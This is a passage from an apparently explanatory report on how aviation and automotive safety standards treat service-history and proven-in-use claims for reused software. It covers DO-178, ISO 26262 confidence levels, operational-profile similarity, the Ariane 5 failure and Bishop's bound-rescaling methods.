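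The software must also be stable. The applicant analyses the changes made during the period and separates design and coding errors from problems that began in the hardware or the system requirements. After the last repair of a safety-related fault, the software should operate long enough to show that the repair worked and that no new safety problem has appeared.

If the supplier has not fixed a safety problem, the applicant has to show that the problem does not matter in the new aircraft. This is difficult because the problem probably does matter if the old and new uses are similar, and the service history is of little value if they are different.

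The old environment must be relevant to the new one, and the applicant must do additional verification where they differ. DO-178B does not specify which features to compare. Ferrell and Ferrell point out that very different uses can expose more hidden faults than similar ones, because they exercise more of the program. The applicant benefits from finding those faults but cannot count the hours from very different uses towards an error rate for the new use.

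The unit used to measure service has to suit the software's function. For software that runs only during landing, the number of landings is a better measure than flight hours. Excluding service in dissimilar conditions can also sharply reduce the total. In one of Ferrell and Ferrell's examples, 10,000 copies of a program are in use, but only ten of them in conditions similar to the proposed ones. DO-178B sets no minimum period. An RTCA committee working on software for ground systems discussed minimums that would rise with criticality, but its members could not agree. The proposals came from software reliability theory, which some members did not consider mature.

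The applicant must propose an acceptable error rate in the plan and explain how it relates to the safety of the system. If the actual rate is higher, the claim does not automatically fail, but the applicant must analyse the errors and review the analysis with the authority. Ferrell and Ferrell see a direct conflict between requiring an acceptable error rate and aviation's refusal to assign failure rates to software. The applicant must justify the proposed rate, but the guidance provides no accepted method for doing so. In their view, the committee behind DO-178B avoided the difficulty by letting authorities judge service history qualitatively.

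Finally, the applicant must assess the effect of modifications. DO-178B has no rule on when a change means the service period must be counted again from zero, or on whether an applicant may submit only the last two years of service history, when the software was probably at its most stable. This is a serious omission, because the applicant should settle both points before analysing the failures, most naturally in the plan.

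### Questions for an assessor

Ferrell and Ferrell turned the conditions into four worksheets with almost 90 questions. Some questions come from DO-178B and others from practice in fields such as nuclear power and medical devices.

| Worksheet | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem reporting | 45 | If users reported the same problem repeatedly, did the supplier log it once or every time? |
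| Operation | 11 | Did the earlier operators have training that the new ones will not get? |
| Computing environment | 12 | How much of the good record is due to fault tolerance in the old computer? |
| Time | 19 | Did the applicant choose an acceptable error rate before analysing the data? |

The question about fault tolerance is particularly hard to answer. The earlier system may have filtered out bad inputs before they reached the software, or trapped its errors before anyone noticed them. The software would look more reliable than it is, and its faults could appear in a new system without those protections. An applicant could use fault trees to estimate how many errors came from the software itself, but the necessary data seldom exist.

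It can also be hard to tell which functions people used. Problem reports show that someone used the function that failed, but a function that never appears in the reports may have worked perfectly or never run. Ferrell and Ferrell suggest surveying past users and testing the rarely used parts of the code.

The worksheets do not specify how much credit a good set of answers is worth. RTCA committee members and a group of certification authorities from Europe, Canada and the United States tried to settle this with tables showing whether service history could fully or partly satisfy each objective. The wider community never accepted these tables. Ferrell and Ferrell attribute this to the inability to quantify what a development process contributes. Without knowing how much a design review improves reliability, for example, an assessor cannot calculate how many hours of operation would replace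 it.

They sort the objectives into six areas: planning, development, verification, quality assurance, configuration management and liaison with the authority. Service history is directly relevant to configuration management, including problem reporting, and to some degree to verification, because the code has run. It provides no direct evidence about the process that produced the software. Both volumes are still on the FAA's list of *Research Reports*, which do not represent official policy or guidance.

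### The later FAA study

The FAA returned to the subject with a study by researchers at the avionics maker Thales, *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016). The study covers software under DO-178C and electronic hardware under its counterpart, DO-254. The researchers asked when an applicant can use service data, whether the data are relevant and sufficient, how users should report problems, and what the applicant should document.

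DO-254 accepts service history, which it calls product service experience, as support for existing hardware and commercial components. According to Ferrell and Ferrell, its main section on the subject closely resembles the one in DO-178B. For level A and B hardware, however, an appendix requires additional design assurance. The applicant must also connect the service experience to an analysis of the paths through which a failure could affect the function. The FAA's *AC 20-152A* adds objectives to those in DO-254, including some for commercial off-the-shelf devices.

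Hardware also wears out, and Mutuel and colleagues warn that some newer chips wear out sooner than older ones, although avionics may have to last 30 years.

The study's central idea is equivalent confidence, meaning that the service data should give the authority as much confidence in the product's maturity as the missing development evidence would have. A product is mature here when its early failures are over and its failure rate has become steady. A steady rate can still be high, so the applicant also has to compare the estimated rate with the required reliability.

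Mutuel and colleagues propose two ways to establish equivalence. In the bottom-up approach, the applicant examines the product in detail, answering questions about its criticality, novelty and complexity, comparing the old and new environments, and fitting a reliability model to the failure data. Any negative answer is a reason to reconsider whether the data are suitable. Most paths through the resulting decision charts end with the applicant discarding the service history, and the researchers see only a restricted case for using it, at level D.

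Poor data is part of the problem. Airlines may report a failure without the flight hours needed to calculate a rate. Repair centres are under pressure to return equipment quickly, so they may replace a whole set of components without finding out which one failed. Even complete flight hours can overstate how long a function ran, because some functions run only when another part of the system has failed. Mutuel and colleagues recommend dividing the number of faults by the time the function actually ran, wherever the applicant can determine that time.

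The top-down approach treats the system as a black box. The applicant derives an equivalent design assurance level from the service data, and this level corresponds to a minimum period of service. The applicant then uses this level and an estimated level of safety to support a claim that the product is as safe as one developed in the usual way. Mutuel and colleagues consider this approach simpler and suitable for every design assurance level, for both software and hardware. However, it needs changes to the guidance, and no certification project had used it when they wrote.

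At level A, though, no black-box record of practical length can show a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, so the claim of equivalence would have to rest mainly on other evidence.

### Reusing approved software

The FAA's Advisory Circular 20-115D, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), recognises DO-178C as an acceptable way to comply with the airworthiness rules, though not the only one. An applicant who chooses it should satisfy all the objectives for the assigned level.

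The circular also covers software that the FAA approved under earlier versions of the guidance. Before reusing it, the applicant checks its usage history for safety-related difficulties in service, mandatory safety orders and unresolved problem reports that could affect the new installation, and plans how to resolve any related software deficiencies. If the history is acceptable, the earlier software level is high enough and the software needs no changes, the applicant can rely on the original approval. The service history can block reuse but earns no credit, because the assurance comes from the earlier approval.

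Another way to depart from DO-178C is to follow a different standard. *Abstraction Layer* (2023), from the joint FAA and EASA SW&AEH Task Force, is about the criteria for accepting alternatives to DO-178C and DO-254. A company whose operating system already meets a standard in another industry might find this route more promising than a claim based on hours of use.

### A commercial operating system at level C

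Suppose a company wants to use a commercial operating system in a unit that monitors an aircraft's cabin air supply and warns the crew of faults. The safety assessment has assigned the function level C. The operating system has run in 40,000 factory controllers for five years, or about 1.75 × 10⁹ hours in total.

Most of those hours can't be counted. Only 2,000 controllers use the same processor as the aircraft unit, and the version on offer has existed for two years, which leaves 3.5 × 10⁷ hours. If only a tenth of these controllers belong to customers who report every problem, 3.5 × 10⁶ hours remain. With no failures in those hours, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

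That is still a good result. The usual limit for a major failure condition on a large airliner is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, so the remaining record is more than ten times as long as the formula requires. The formula's assumptions are as doubtful here as they were for the operating system proposed for SIL 3. But even if the authority accepted the number, most of the 62 objectives would remain:

| Area | What the history could support | What it leaves open |
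|---|---|---|
| Planning | Nothing | Plans for the aircraft project, including the case for using the history |
| Development | Nothing directly | Requirements, a design description and links from both to the code |
| Verification by running the code | Evidence that commonly used functions work on this processor | Unused functions and responses to abnormal inputs |
| Verification by review and coverage | Nothing directly | Reviews of the design and code, and tests that execute every statement |
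| Configuration management | The supplier's records of versions, problems and repairs | Control of the version installed in the aircraft |
| Quality assurance | Signs that the supplier followed its own reporting procedure | Evidence that someone checked the development work |
| Liaison with the authority | Nothing | Agreement on the plan and a final account of compliance |

New code that connects the operating system to the aircraft's hardware has no service history. Ferrell and Ferrell recommend treating it as newly developed software.

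The hardest item is the requirement for tests that execute every statement in the program. Factory records show how long the operating system ran, but not which statements it executed. A commercial operating system also contains many features that the cabin air unit will never use. Mutuel and colleagues note that an applicant can leave this unused code in place at level D, because the guidance for that level does not require tests to cover the program's structure. This makes service history convenient for commercial software whose source code the applicant cannot obtain. Mutuel and colleagues consider the approach unacceptable at level C and see no easy way to define an equivalent amount of service.

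The company could buy access to the source code, write the missing requirements and run the coverage tests itself. The service history would then help it decide where to look first, since functions that nobody used in the factories need the most attention. If the supplier refuses access, another 3.5 × 10⁶ hours without a failure would not help.

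## How does the automotive standard ISO 26262 treat proven-in-use claims?

ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. According to ISO (2012), IEC 61508 is for one-off or low-volume systems, which engineers install in a plant and then validate there. A car maker has to validate a design before mass production begins. Mass production also creates operating history quickly. A million cars that each run for 400 hours a year accumulate 4 × 10⁸ hours annually. The fleet of 2,000 valve controllers would need about 23 years to accumulate that many.

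ISO 26262 uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) instead of SILs. They run from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers identify the hazardous events that a malfunction could cause and set a safety goal for each. In one of ISO's examples, an airbag could inflate without cause, so the safety goal is that it inflates only if a crash requires it. Each safety goal has an ASIL, which depends on how severe the harm could be, how often people are in a situation where the malfunction could cause it, and whether they could still control the outcome.

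### The candidate and the credit

Clause 14 of Part 8 contains the rules for proven-in-use claims. In the current edition (ISO, 2018), it first covers the credit itself, then the minimum information about the reused part, changes to that part, and field data.

ISO 26262 calls the reused part the "candidate". According to Schlummer's (2012) doctoral thesis on these rules, *Beitrag zur Entwicklung einer alternativen Vorgehensweise für eine Proven-in-Use-Argumentation in der Automobilindustrie*, a candidate can be a whole system, a function, a hardware or software component, or a single product of development work, such as a test specification or an algorithm. Its definition and conditions of use must be identical or very similar to those of an item already in service.

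A successful claim lets the manufacturer skip development activities for the candidate, but not for the rest of the system. For example, if the candidate is only the source code of a control unit, the manufacturer still has to develop new hardware to the standard and test the two together. The field data must show that the candidate is at least as safe as one developed to ISO 26262, or the manufacturer has to do that development.

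Some experts doubt that anyone can use the clause. Schlummer sees a contradiction in the fact that ISO 26262 exempts systems already in production or development when it appeared, while his list of possible candidates includes parts that predate the standard. The exemption seems intended only to let manufacturers keep producing existing systems without applying the standard retrospectively. The 2018 edition covers alterations to existing systems and their integration with new ones, and in those cases a manufacturer needs a way to justify the old part.

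The manufacturer must have the candidate's specification, the relevant safety goals or requirements with their ASILs, and a description of the foreseeable operating situations and interfaces. If the candidate has no ASIL yet, ASIL D applies. The manufacturer must also describe the earlier use, including the environment, the connected equipment and the candidate's performance.

### Analysis of changes

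The manufacturer then identifies every change to the candidate or its surroundings and assesses how each one affects safety. Changes to the candidate include new functions, software corrections and new development tools. Changes to its surroundings include a different position in the car and an update to another component that communicates with it. A change is acceptable if the manufacturer shows that it has no effect on the safety of the whole system.

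Under ISO 26262, new configuration or calibration data also counts as a change to the candidate if differences in that data could make the candidate violate a safety goal. This matters because manufacturers often fit the same control unit to several car models and adjust it for each one. A record from one model may therefore not carry over to another, even if the hardware and software are identical.

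### Observable incidents

Clause 14 limits the rate of observable incidents. An observable incident is an event that the manufacturer can observe, that originates in the candidate, and that could violate a safety goal, even if it causes no accident.

Counting only accidents or confirmed dangerous failures would miss much of the evidence. ISO explains that a malfunction harms people only if they are exposed to it and cannot control the outcome. An airbag fault that could cause a crash on a motorway hurts nobody if the airbag inflates in an empty parked car. Confirming that a failure was dangerous may also require an investigation, and a workshop may replace the part without one.

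Schlummer objects that "potential" is imprecise because almost any fault has some potential to cause harm. The manufacturer should therefore define which incidents count before searching the records, or it could exclude inconvenient ones afterwards.

Even with a clear definition, incidents can be hard to find. Manufacturers built their warranty databases mainly to settle costs with workshops, and an entry may contain only "electrical fault" or "short circuit". Schlummer suggests combining these entries with the fault codes that workshops read from the car's control units. The codes alone are not enough, because the same fault may appear several times during one visit, and repair work can trigger codes. He also cites experience that input errors can make up to 20% of database entries unusable.

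### Limits and required hours

The limits apply separately to each safety goal:

| ASIL | Limit on incidents per hour | Hours required with no incidents | Provisional limit per hour | Hours for provisional credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁶ |
| B and C | 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁷ |
| D | 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁸ |

Schlummer takes the limits and the hours for full credit from a 2010 text of the standard. The 12 million hours that Analog Devices calculates for the 2018 edition match the row for ASIL A. The hours for provisional credit come from applying the same formula to the looser limits. Schlummer finds no explanation in the standard for why ASIL B and C have the same limit.

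A record with incidents can still support a proven-in-use claim, but it must be longer. Schlummer calculates that a candidate at ASIL C with four incidents needs 5.9 × 10⁸ hours, almost five times the total for a candidate with none.

Each unit in the record must also have at least a year of operation. This prevents a manufacturer from reaching the total by observing a huge number of new cars for a few weeks, which might not include a winter. The car industry usually assumes 400 operating hours a year when it has no better figure.

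The formula assumes a constant incident rate, but Schlummer cites studies in which complex electronics failed much more often early in life. The standard requires additional measures if the rate is not constant, but gives no details. Schlummer therefore proposes using repair and mileage data to estimate how the rate changes over time. A manufacturer that receives data only during a two-year warranty could also collect 1.2 × 10⁹ hours without learning anything about cars in their tenth year.

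### Why the 70% confidence level is weaker

The required hours are low for these limits because the standard uses 70% confidence. With no incidents, the chi-squared value at this level is 2.41, so the hours for ASIL A are

T = (2.41 / 2) / 10⁻⁷ = 1.2 × 10⁷

At 95% confidence, the same limit would require 3.0 × 10⁷ hours.

The lower confidence level of 70% lets more bad candidates through. A candidate whose true rate is twice the limit has a 9% chance of a clean record of the required length, compared with 0.25% at 95% confidence. A manufacturer that submitted ten such candidates could expect about one to pass.

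Schlummer notes that 90%, 95% and 99% are the usual confidence levels in practice. He also sees a discrepancy in the standard, which specifies a lower confidence limit although the formula gives an upper limit on the incident rate. The two are equivalent because the formula contains the mean time to failure, and a lower limit on that time is an upper limit on the rate.

Other requirements partly compensate for the low confidence level. The limits are strict, with ASIL D requiring four times as many clean hours as IEC's table lists for SIL 3 at 95% confidence, though the two grades are not equivalent. Counting potential violations also helps. If only one incident in ten would have been dangerous on the road, the rate of dangerous failures is a tenth of the incident rate, which more than makes up for the difference between 70% and 95% confidence.

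This helps only if the manufacturer finds the incidents. At 70% confidence, one incident doubles the required hours, so a claim that should fail can succeed if the manufacturer overlooks an incident.

Review adds some protection. According to ISO's 2012 guideline, items at ASIL C and D need a functional safety assessment, which examines whether the whole item is safe. A manufacturer can omit this assessment at ASIL B but must still have the proven-in-use argument reviewed. At ASIL A, the guideline mentions reviews only of the hazard analysis and other safety analyses.

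### Provisional credit

A manufacturer may want to reuse a part before collecting all the required hours. In this interim period, the standard allows an incident rate three times as high, provided that no observable incident has occurred. Schlummer points out that the standard does not justify the factor of three.

The provisional rule requires only a third of the hours, so the evidence is much weaker. A clean record of 4 × 10⁸ hours gives 33% confidence that a candidate meets the full ASIL D limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A candidate three times worse than that limit would have a 30% chance of passing. The manufacturer therefore needs to keep monitoring the cars on the road, since later incidents could undermine a claim it has already based a new design on.

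### An airbag control unit

Part 10 of the standard, which is guidance, includes a worked example of a proven-in-use argument that defines the item and the candidate, analyses the changes and then addresses the target values. Invented figures for an airbag control unit can illustrate the same steps.

Suppose a car maker wants to reuse the unit in a new model, and the safety goal of preventing unintended inflation is rated ASIL D. The unit is the candidate, and the item is the whole airbag system, including the crash sensors and the airbags. The new model needs different crash thresholds, which are calibration data that directly affect the safety goal. The car maker could limit the claim to the unit's hardware and basic software, and develop the new thresholds in accordance with ISO 26262.

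The unit has been in 1.2 million cars, each observed for two years at 400 hours a year, for a total of 9.6 × 10⁸ hours. With no incidents, the record is long enough for provisional credit but not for full credit. If the unit then causes one airbag to inflate when it shouldn't, the provisional rule no longer applies and the requirement for full credit rises to 2.44 × 10⁹ hours. To reach it without another incident, the car maker would have to observe about 1.85 million more cars for two years each.

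These hours are also poor evidence for the opposite safety goal, that the airbag inflates when a crash requires it. That function acts only in a crash, so the number of crashes matters more than the hours of driving. Analog Devices notes that ISO 26262, unlike IEC 61508, has no separate low-demand mode. The unit's self-tests might reveal some faults that would prevent inflation, but a fault they miss could remain hidden throughout the 9.6 × 10⁸ hours.

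### Popular models and small series

Under the same assumptions, each car contributes at most 800 hours during a two-year warranty. For a clean record, a manufacturer then needs the following production:

| ASIL | Cars needed | Production time at 30,000 cars a month | Production time at 1,000 cars a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15,000 | 2 weeks | 15 years |
| B and C | 150,000 | 5 months | 150 years |
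| D | 1.5 million | 4 years and 2 months | 1,500 years |

The manufacturer of the popular model must also wait up to two years for the last cars to complete their warranty period. Even so, it could reach the total for ASIL B while the model is still in production, whereas the small-series manufacturer never could. The small manufacturer's best option is to buy a part that is already in a popular model, because operating hours from different models count together if the part and its conditions of use are similar enough.

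Schlummer assumes production of 30,000 cars a month, which he calls utopian for a single model. He calculates that the manufacturer would need 76 months of production for ASIL D with one incident. Under his assumptions, however, 76 months would provide at most 1.8 × 10⁹ of the required 2.44 × 10⁹ hours. Building enough cars would take about 102 months, which strengthens his point that the requirement is impractical.

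He concludes that the limits are almost disproportionately strict. The limit for ASIL D is the same as aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, and he argues that airlines can collect the necessary hours while car makers cannot. But car makers seem able to collect hours faster than airlines. Littlewood and Strigini's fleet of 1,000 airliners would collect about 10⁸ hours in 30 years, while one year's production of the popular car model provides almost three times as many during the warranty period alone.

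The large number of cars on the road is also a reason for strict limits. If a million cars each run for 400 hours a year, a rate of 10⁻⁹ incidents per hour would mean one incident every two and a half years for a single safety goal. At 10⁻⁷, there would be 40 incidents a year.

### The next edition

The 2018 edition is still in force. ISO has scheduled a 12-week ballot on a draft of the new Part 8 to start on 14 October 2026. The draft's scope still includes the proven-in-use argument. UL Solutions, a testing and certification company, predicted in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the third edition would not appear until 2027.

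Manufacturers can also use a newer framework, ISO/PAS 8926 (ISO, 2024), to qualify existing software for safety-related systems when it was not developed under ISO 26262. Among other things, engineers consider whether the software needs external safety mechanisms to detect and control its failures. HORIBA MIRA's presentation *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025) mentions Linux as an example of the complex software that manufacturers want to reuse. It lists the framework's integration into the next edition of ISO 26262 as an open question.

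## When does past use resemble future use closely enough?

IEC 61508 requires the old and new conditions of use to be sufficiently close, IEC 61511 requires similar operating environments, and ISO 26262 requires identical or very similar conditions. None of these standards gives a measure of closeness. The mathematics of operational profiles provides a measure that depends on how low a failure probability the manufacturer wants to claim.

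### The profile as a probability distribution

The operational profile is a probability distribution over a program's inputs, and the pfd is the total probability of the inputs that the program handles wrongly. In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) therefore treat the failure rate as constant only if both the program and its profile stay the same. Ladkin and Littlewood also count as inputs any corrupted data that a fault elsewhere in the system might pass to the program. For the valve controller's shutdown function, one input is the whole series of readings during one dangerous rise in pressure.

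Suppose the firmware handles every rise correctly unless the pressure sensor is restarting after a brief loss of power. The old plants have steady power supplies and the new plant does not:

| Kind of demand | Handled correctly? | Frequency in old plants | Frequency in new plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rise | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Fast rise | Yes | 0.099999 | 0.099 |
| Rise while the sensor restarts | No | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

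The same firmware has a pfd of 10⁻⁶ in the old plants and 10⁻³ in the new one. If the old plants recorded 300,000 demands, there is a 74% chance that the firmware handled all of them without failure. An assessor would use that failure-free record to calculate a 95% upper bound of 10⁻⁵, which is enough for SIL 4 in IEC's table. The true pfd in the new plant is 100 times this bound and falls in the SIL 2 band.

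Yet the two profiles are almost the same. Let δ be the share of demands that would have to change from one kind to another to turn the old profile into the new one, which is half the sum of the differences between their frequencies. In the worst case, all these demands change from inputs that work to inputs that fail, so

new pfd ≤ old pfd + δ

Two profiles are close enough if δ is small compared with the pfd the manufacturer claims. In the example, δ is 0.000999, which hardly affects a claimed pfd of 10⁻² but invalidates a claim of 10⁻⁵.

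### Why Ladkin and Littlewood demand an identical profile

Ladkin and Littlewood defend their demand for identical input distributions with the example of software that has a maintenance mode, which lets technicians inspect its internal data. In this mode the software rarely produces the output that its critical function requires. A particular combination of inputs switches the mode on. The developer and the maintainers know that combination, but the customer may not.

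The developer's operating history will usually leave out time spent in maintenance mode, since it seems irrelevant to normal use. Suppose the customer's application reproduces the old input distribution exactly, except that it occasionally generates the combination that switches the mode on. The software will fail every time this happens, and the history contains no sign of the problem. Ladkin and Littlewood add that a malicious insider who knew the combination could disable the function almost continuously, so past frequencies are no guide when an attacker chooses the inputs.

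The example shows that a small difference between profiles can invalidate a claim, but not quite that the profiles must be identical. If the combination occurs once in 10,000 demands, it adds 10⁻⁴ to the probability of failure on demand, and a claim of 10⁻² can still hold.

Their other example is harder to answer. Assessors were checking whether some moderately critical software depended on its surroundings. The developer assured them that it did not depend on GPS. The software did not need location information, and the developer had deliberately avoided library functions known to use GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. Ladkin and Littlewood do not explain why. The cause may have been timing, because many systems also take their clock time from GPS satellites.

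Nobody had listed the satellite signal as an input, so it would not have appeared in an operational profile. Two sites could match on every recorded variable and still differ in the signal. Requiring identical distributions would not solve this, because an assessor can compare only the variables that somebody has identified.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software reused from Ariane 4.

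The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Before lift-off, an alignment function worked out which way was down and which way was north. Its results were meaningless once the rocket moved, but on Ariane 4 the function kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. This allowed the launch team to restart a countdown that had stopped in its last few seconds, without waiting at least 45 minutes for a new alignment. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it, presumably because engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

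The alignment function converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables that might overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, partly to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the three values small enough. That was true of this value on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster. The value overflowed about 30 seconds after lift-off, and the backup unit shut down. The active unit ran the same software and failed in the same way about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

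Values this large never occurred on Ariane 4 but did occur on a normal Ariane 5 flight. Schäbe and Braband assume that the unit worked without error on all 116 Ariane 4 missions, at about an hour each, and point out that this is far too little operating time for any SIL. Even a million more Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault, because they would not have produced such values.

The engineers could have found the mismatch without statistics, because they knew the planned trajectory. But the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. In 1992 they also decided to use a software model of the unit in the full-system simulations, partly because they considered the real unit already fully qualified. The Inquiry Board saw a "definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated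 the unit. A ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the failure.

### Bishop's method for rescaling a bound

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody could use a program's failures in one environment to predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to describe the stress an environment places on software. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) describes that stress by how often each part of the program runs.

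He starts with a program whose profile is stable and whose engineers correct every fault as soon as it causes a failure. If a fault causes a failure with probability λ on each run, the chance that it stays hidden for T runs and then causes a failure on the next one is

λ(1 − λ)<sup>T</sup>

A fault with a large λ has probably caused a failure before then, and a fault with a very small λ is unlikely to cause one on the next run. The expression is largest when λ = 1/(T + 1), and even there it is less than 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. If the program began with N faults, its probability of failure on the next run is therefore less than N/(eT).

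To adjust this bound, engineers divide the code into segments that contain no branches. Let L<sub>j</sub> be the number of lines in segment j, L the total number of lines, and q<sub>j</sub> and q′<sub>j</sub> the average number of times the segment executes per run in the old and new use. They then multiply the bound by

S = Σ (L<sub>j</sub> / L) × (q′<sub>j</sub> / q<sub>j</sub>)

In one of Bishop's examples, a program has three segments of equal length. One always runs, and then one of two branches follows. In the old use, 99% of runs took the left branch, and in the new use, half do. The ratios of new to old use are 1 for the common segment, 0.505 for the left branch and 50 for the right, so S is 17.2. If the use instead changes from an even split to 99% left, the ratios are 1, 1.98 and 0.02, and S is exactly 1. Bishop calls a test profile "fair" if no change of profile would raise the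 bound. An even split is fair in this program because the branches are equally long. Real programs have loops, shared subroutines and decisions that depend on one another, so he doubts that engineers could make their tests perfectly fair.

Bishop tried the method on a reactor-protection program with 12 known faults. He ran it 10,000 times with inputs concentrated in the middle of their range and measured how often each segment executed. For a new profile concentrated at the extremes, S was 346, and he calculated that the maximum for any profile was 1,059. When the test inputs were spread evenly over the range, that maximum fell to 6.6. He then used the measured failure rates of the 12 faults to calculate the effect of switching between the central and even profiles, and the results stayed within the rescaled bounds.

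The correction can greatly weaken the original claim. With 12 faults and 10,000 runs, the first bound is 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ per run. Multiplying it by 346 gives 0.15, and multiplying it by 1,059 gives 0.47, which is too high to be useful for a safety function.

The method also requires the code, counts of how often each segment runs in the past and future uses, and an estimate of how many faults the program had at the start. The valve controller's manufacturer has the code, but the 2,000 units did not record how often each segment ran. To find out, the manufacturer would have to run recorded inputs from the plants through a copy of the firmware modified to count this.

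Bishop also assumes that each fault lies in a single segment, that every line is equally likely to contain one, and that failures increase in proportion to how often the faulty segment runs. He concedes that the last assumption is open to challenge, because the data can change while the execution count stays the same. On Ariane 5, for example, the alignment code ran for about 40 seconds of flight, as it had on Ariane 4, so its ratio would have been close to 1 even though the chance of an overflow had gone from zero to near certainty. S is also an average over possible fault locations, so a program whose faults lie in rarely used code could do worse than the rescaled bound.

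### A simpler correction for the 2,000 controllers

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, offer a correction that needs neither the code nor an estimate of the number of faults. It applies to a clean record that engineers can sort into classes of demand. Suppose the record contains n<sub>i</sub> demands of class i, which has an unknown failure probability q<sub>i</sub> and will make up a share p<sub>i</sub> of future demands. At 95% confidence, a clean record rules out any combination for which Σ n<sub>i</sub>q<sub>i</sub> is greater than 3.0. The future pfd is Σ p<sub>i</sub>q<sub>i</sub>. In the worst case, all the remaining unreliability is in the class with the most future use for each past demand, so

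new bound = 3.0 × the largest value of p<sub>i</sub> / n<sub>i</sub>

In one numerical example, 3,000 failure-free tests support an upper bound of 0.001 on the probability of failure on demand, but only six of those tests belong to one rare class of demand. If that class grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of demands, the bound rises to 0.051, the same as if testers had run only 59 tests. Adding 300 failure-free tests of the rare class would lower the bound to 0.0022, and adding 300 of every class would restore it to 0.001.

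For a function that runs continuously, hours in each mode replace the number of demands. Suppose the valve controller has separate control modes for liquids and gases, and only a tenth of the fleet's 3.5 × 10⁷ hours were in gas mode. If the new plant handles only gas, the 95% bound is

3.0 × 1 / (3.5 × 10⁶) = 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

This bound is ten times the original 8.6 × 10⁻⁸ and moves the claim from the SIL 3 band to SIL 2. If the new plant uses gas mode half the time, the bound is 4.3 × 10⁻⁷. If it uses gas mode a tenth of the time, as the old plants did, the original bound still applies.

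The system might fail on every demand of a class that never occurred in the record, so the assessor has to add that class's entire share of future demands to the bound. Demands that coincide with a sensor restart add 0.001 to the bound of 10⁻⁵, for a total of 0.00101. That is just above the true pfd of 0.001, so the correction works, but only if somebody has thought to treat sensor restarts as a separate class.

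The correction also assumes that the mix of inputs within each class stays the same. Liquids at high and low temperatures may need different calculations, in which case liquid mode needs at least two classes. Engineers can probably list reasonable classes for a protection function with a few measured inputs, but doing so is much harder for an operating system or an AI agent.

### Identity or similarity?

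Schäbe and Braband ask only for similar environments, but they agree that Ariane 5's different trajectory would have invalidated any claim based on Ariane 4. They add that someone would also have had to show that the rest of the rocket was similar enough. IEC 61508 similarly allows differences that the manufacturer has covered in an impact analysis.

In principle, a proven-in-use claim can tolerate a difference δ between past and future use if δ is small compared with the claim's target probability of failure on demand (pfd). But showing that δ is small can take as much work as testing the program again. To show with 95% confidence that inputs missing from the old record make up less than one in 100,000 demands, an assessor would have to observe 300,000 demands in the new plant without seeing such an input. The same number of demands without a failure would directly support a pfd claim of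 10⁻⁵. For a pfd claim of 10⁻², comparing a few thousand demands may be enough. For much stricter claims, the argument for similarity has to rest on engineering reasons why a particular input cannot occur, or why the program would treat it like inputs already in the record.

An ordinary statistical test can miss an important difference between the two profiles. In a sample of 100 demands from the new plant, there is only about a 10% chance that any coincide with a sensor restart. The profiles would usually look identical, even though the pfd is 1,000 times higher in one plant than in the other.

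The easiest way for an assessor to look for a mismatch is to compare ranges. The Inquiry Board recommended that engineers identify every assumption in the code about the values it will receive, and check the range of each variable. For a reused controller, they would compare the highest and lowest values in the operating record, and how fast each value changed, with what they expect in the new plant.

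Assessors can also disturb conditions that supposedly don't matter, as they did with the GPS jammer. They could interrupt the power, disconnect the network or leave the controller running for months without a restart. Of these checks, only this one can reveal an influence nobody has listed, although somebody still has to think of the disturbance.

The old record may show how much the program's fault rate depends on how it is used. Suppose the 2,000 controllers had no dangerous failures but 40 minor software faults, 30 in the 200 units that handled gas and 10 in the 1,800 that handled liquids. The fault rate per unit was then 27 times higher for gas, so an assessor should not apply the fleet's average to a gas plant.

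Before the controller takes over the safety function, engineers can connect it to the new plant's sensors with its outputs disabled and record what it receives. Bishop suggests continuing to monitor the profile after installation and adjusting the bound if the profile changes. Monitoring can be much faster than waiting for demands, because many of the relevant conditions also occur between them. If each sensor restart takes ten seconds and restarts are unrelated to rises in pressure, a frequency of 0.001 means nearly nine restarts a day, compared with about three a year in the old plants. Engineers would see the difference in a week's log, even if the new plant has only one dangerous rise in pressure a year.

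## How complete must the failure records be?

Even if the old and new uses match perfectly, the record may leave out failures. Ladkin and Littlewood stress that the formulas concern all failures that happened, including those nobody observed. If a controller failed to close its valve and an operator closed it by hand without telling anyone, that failure still belongs in the calculation. They also want the record to be free of false reports. A false report is less dangerous than a missing one, because it only makes the product look worse than it is.

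### The bound when some failures go unrecorded

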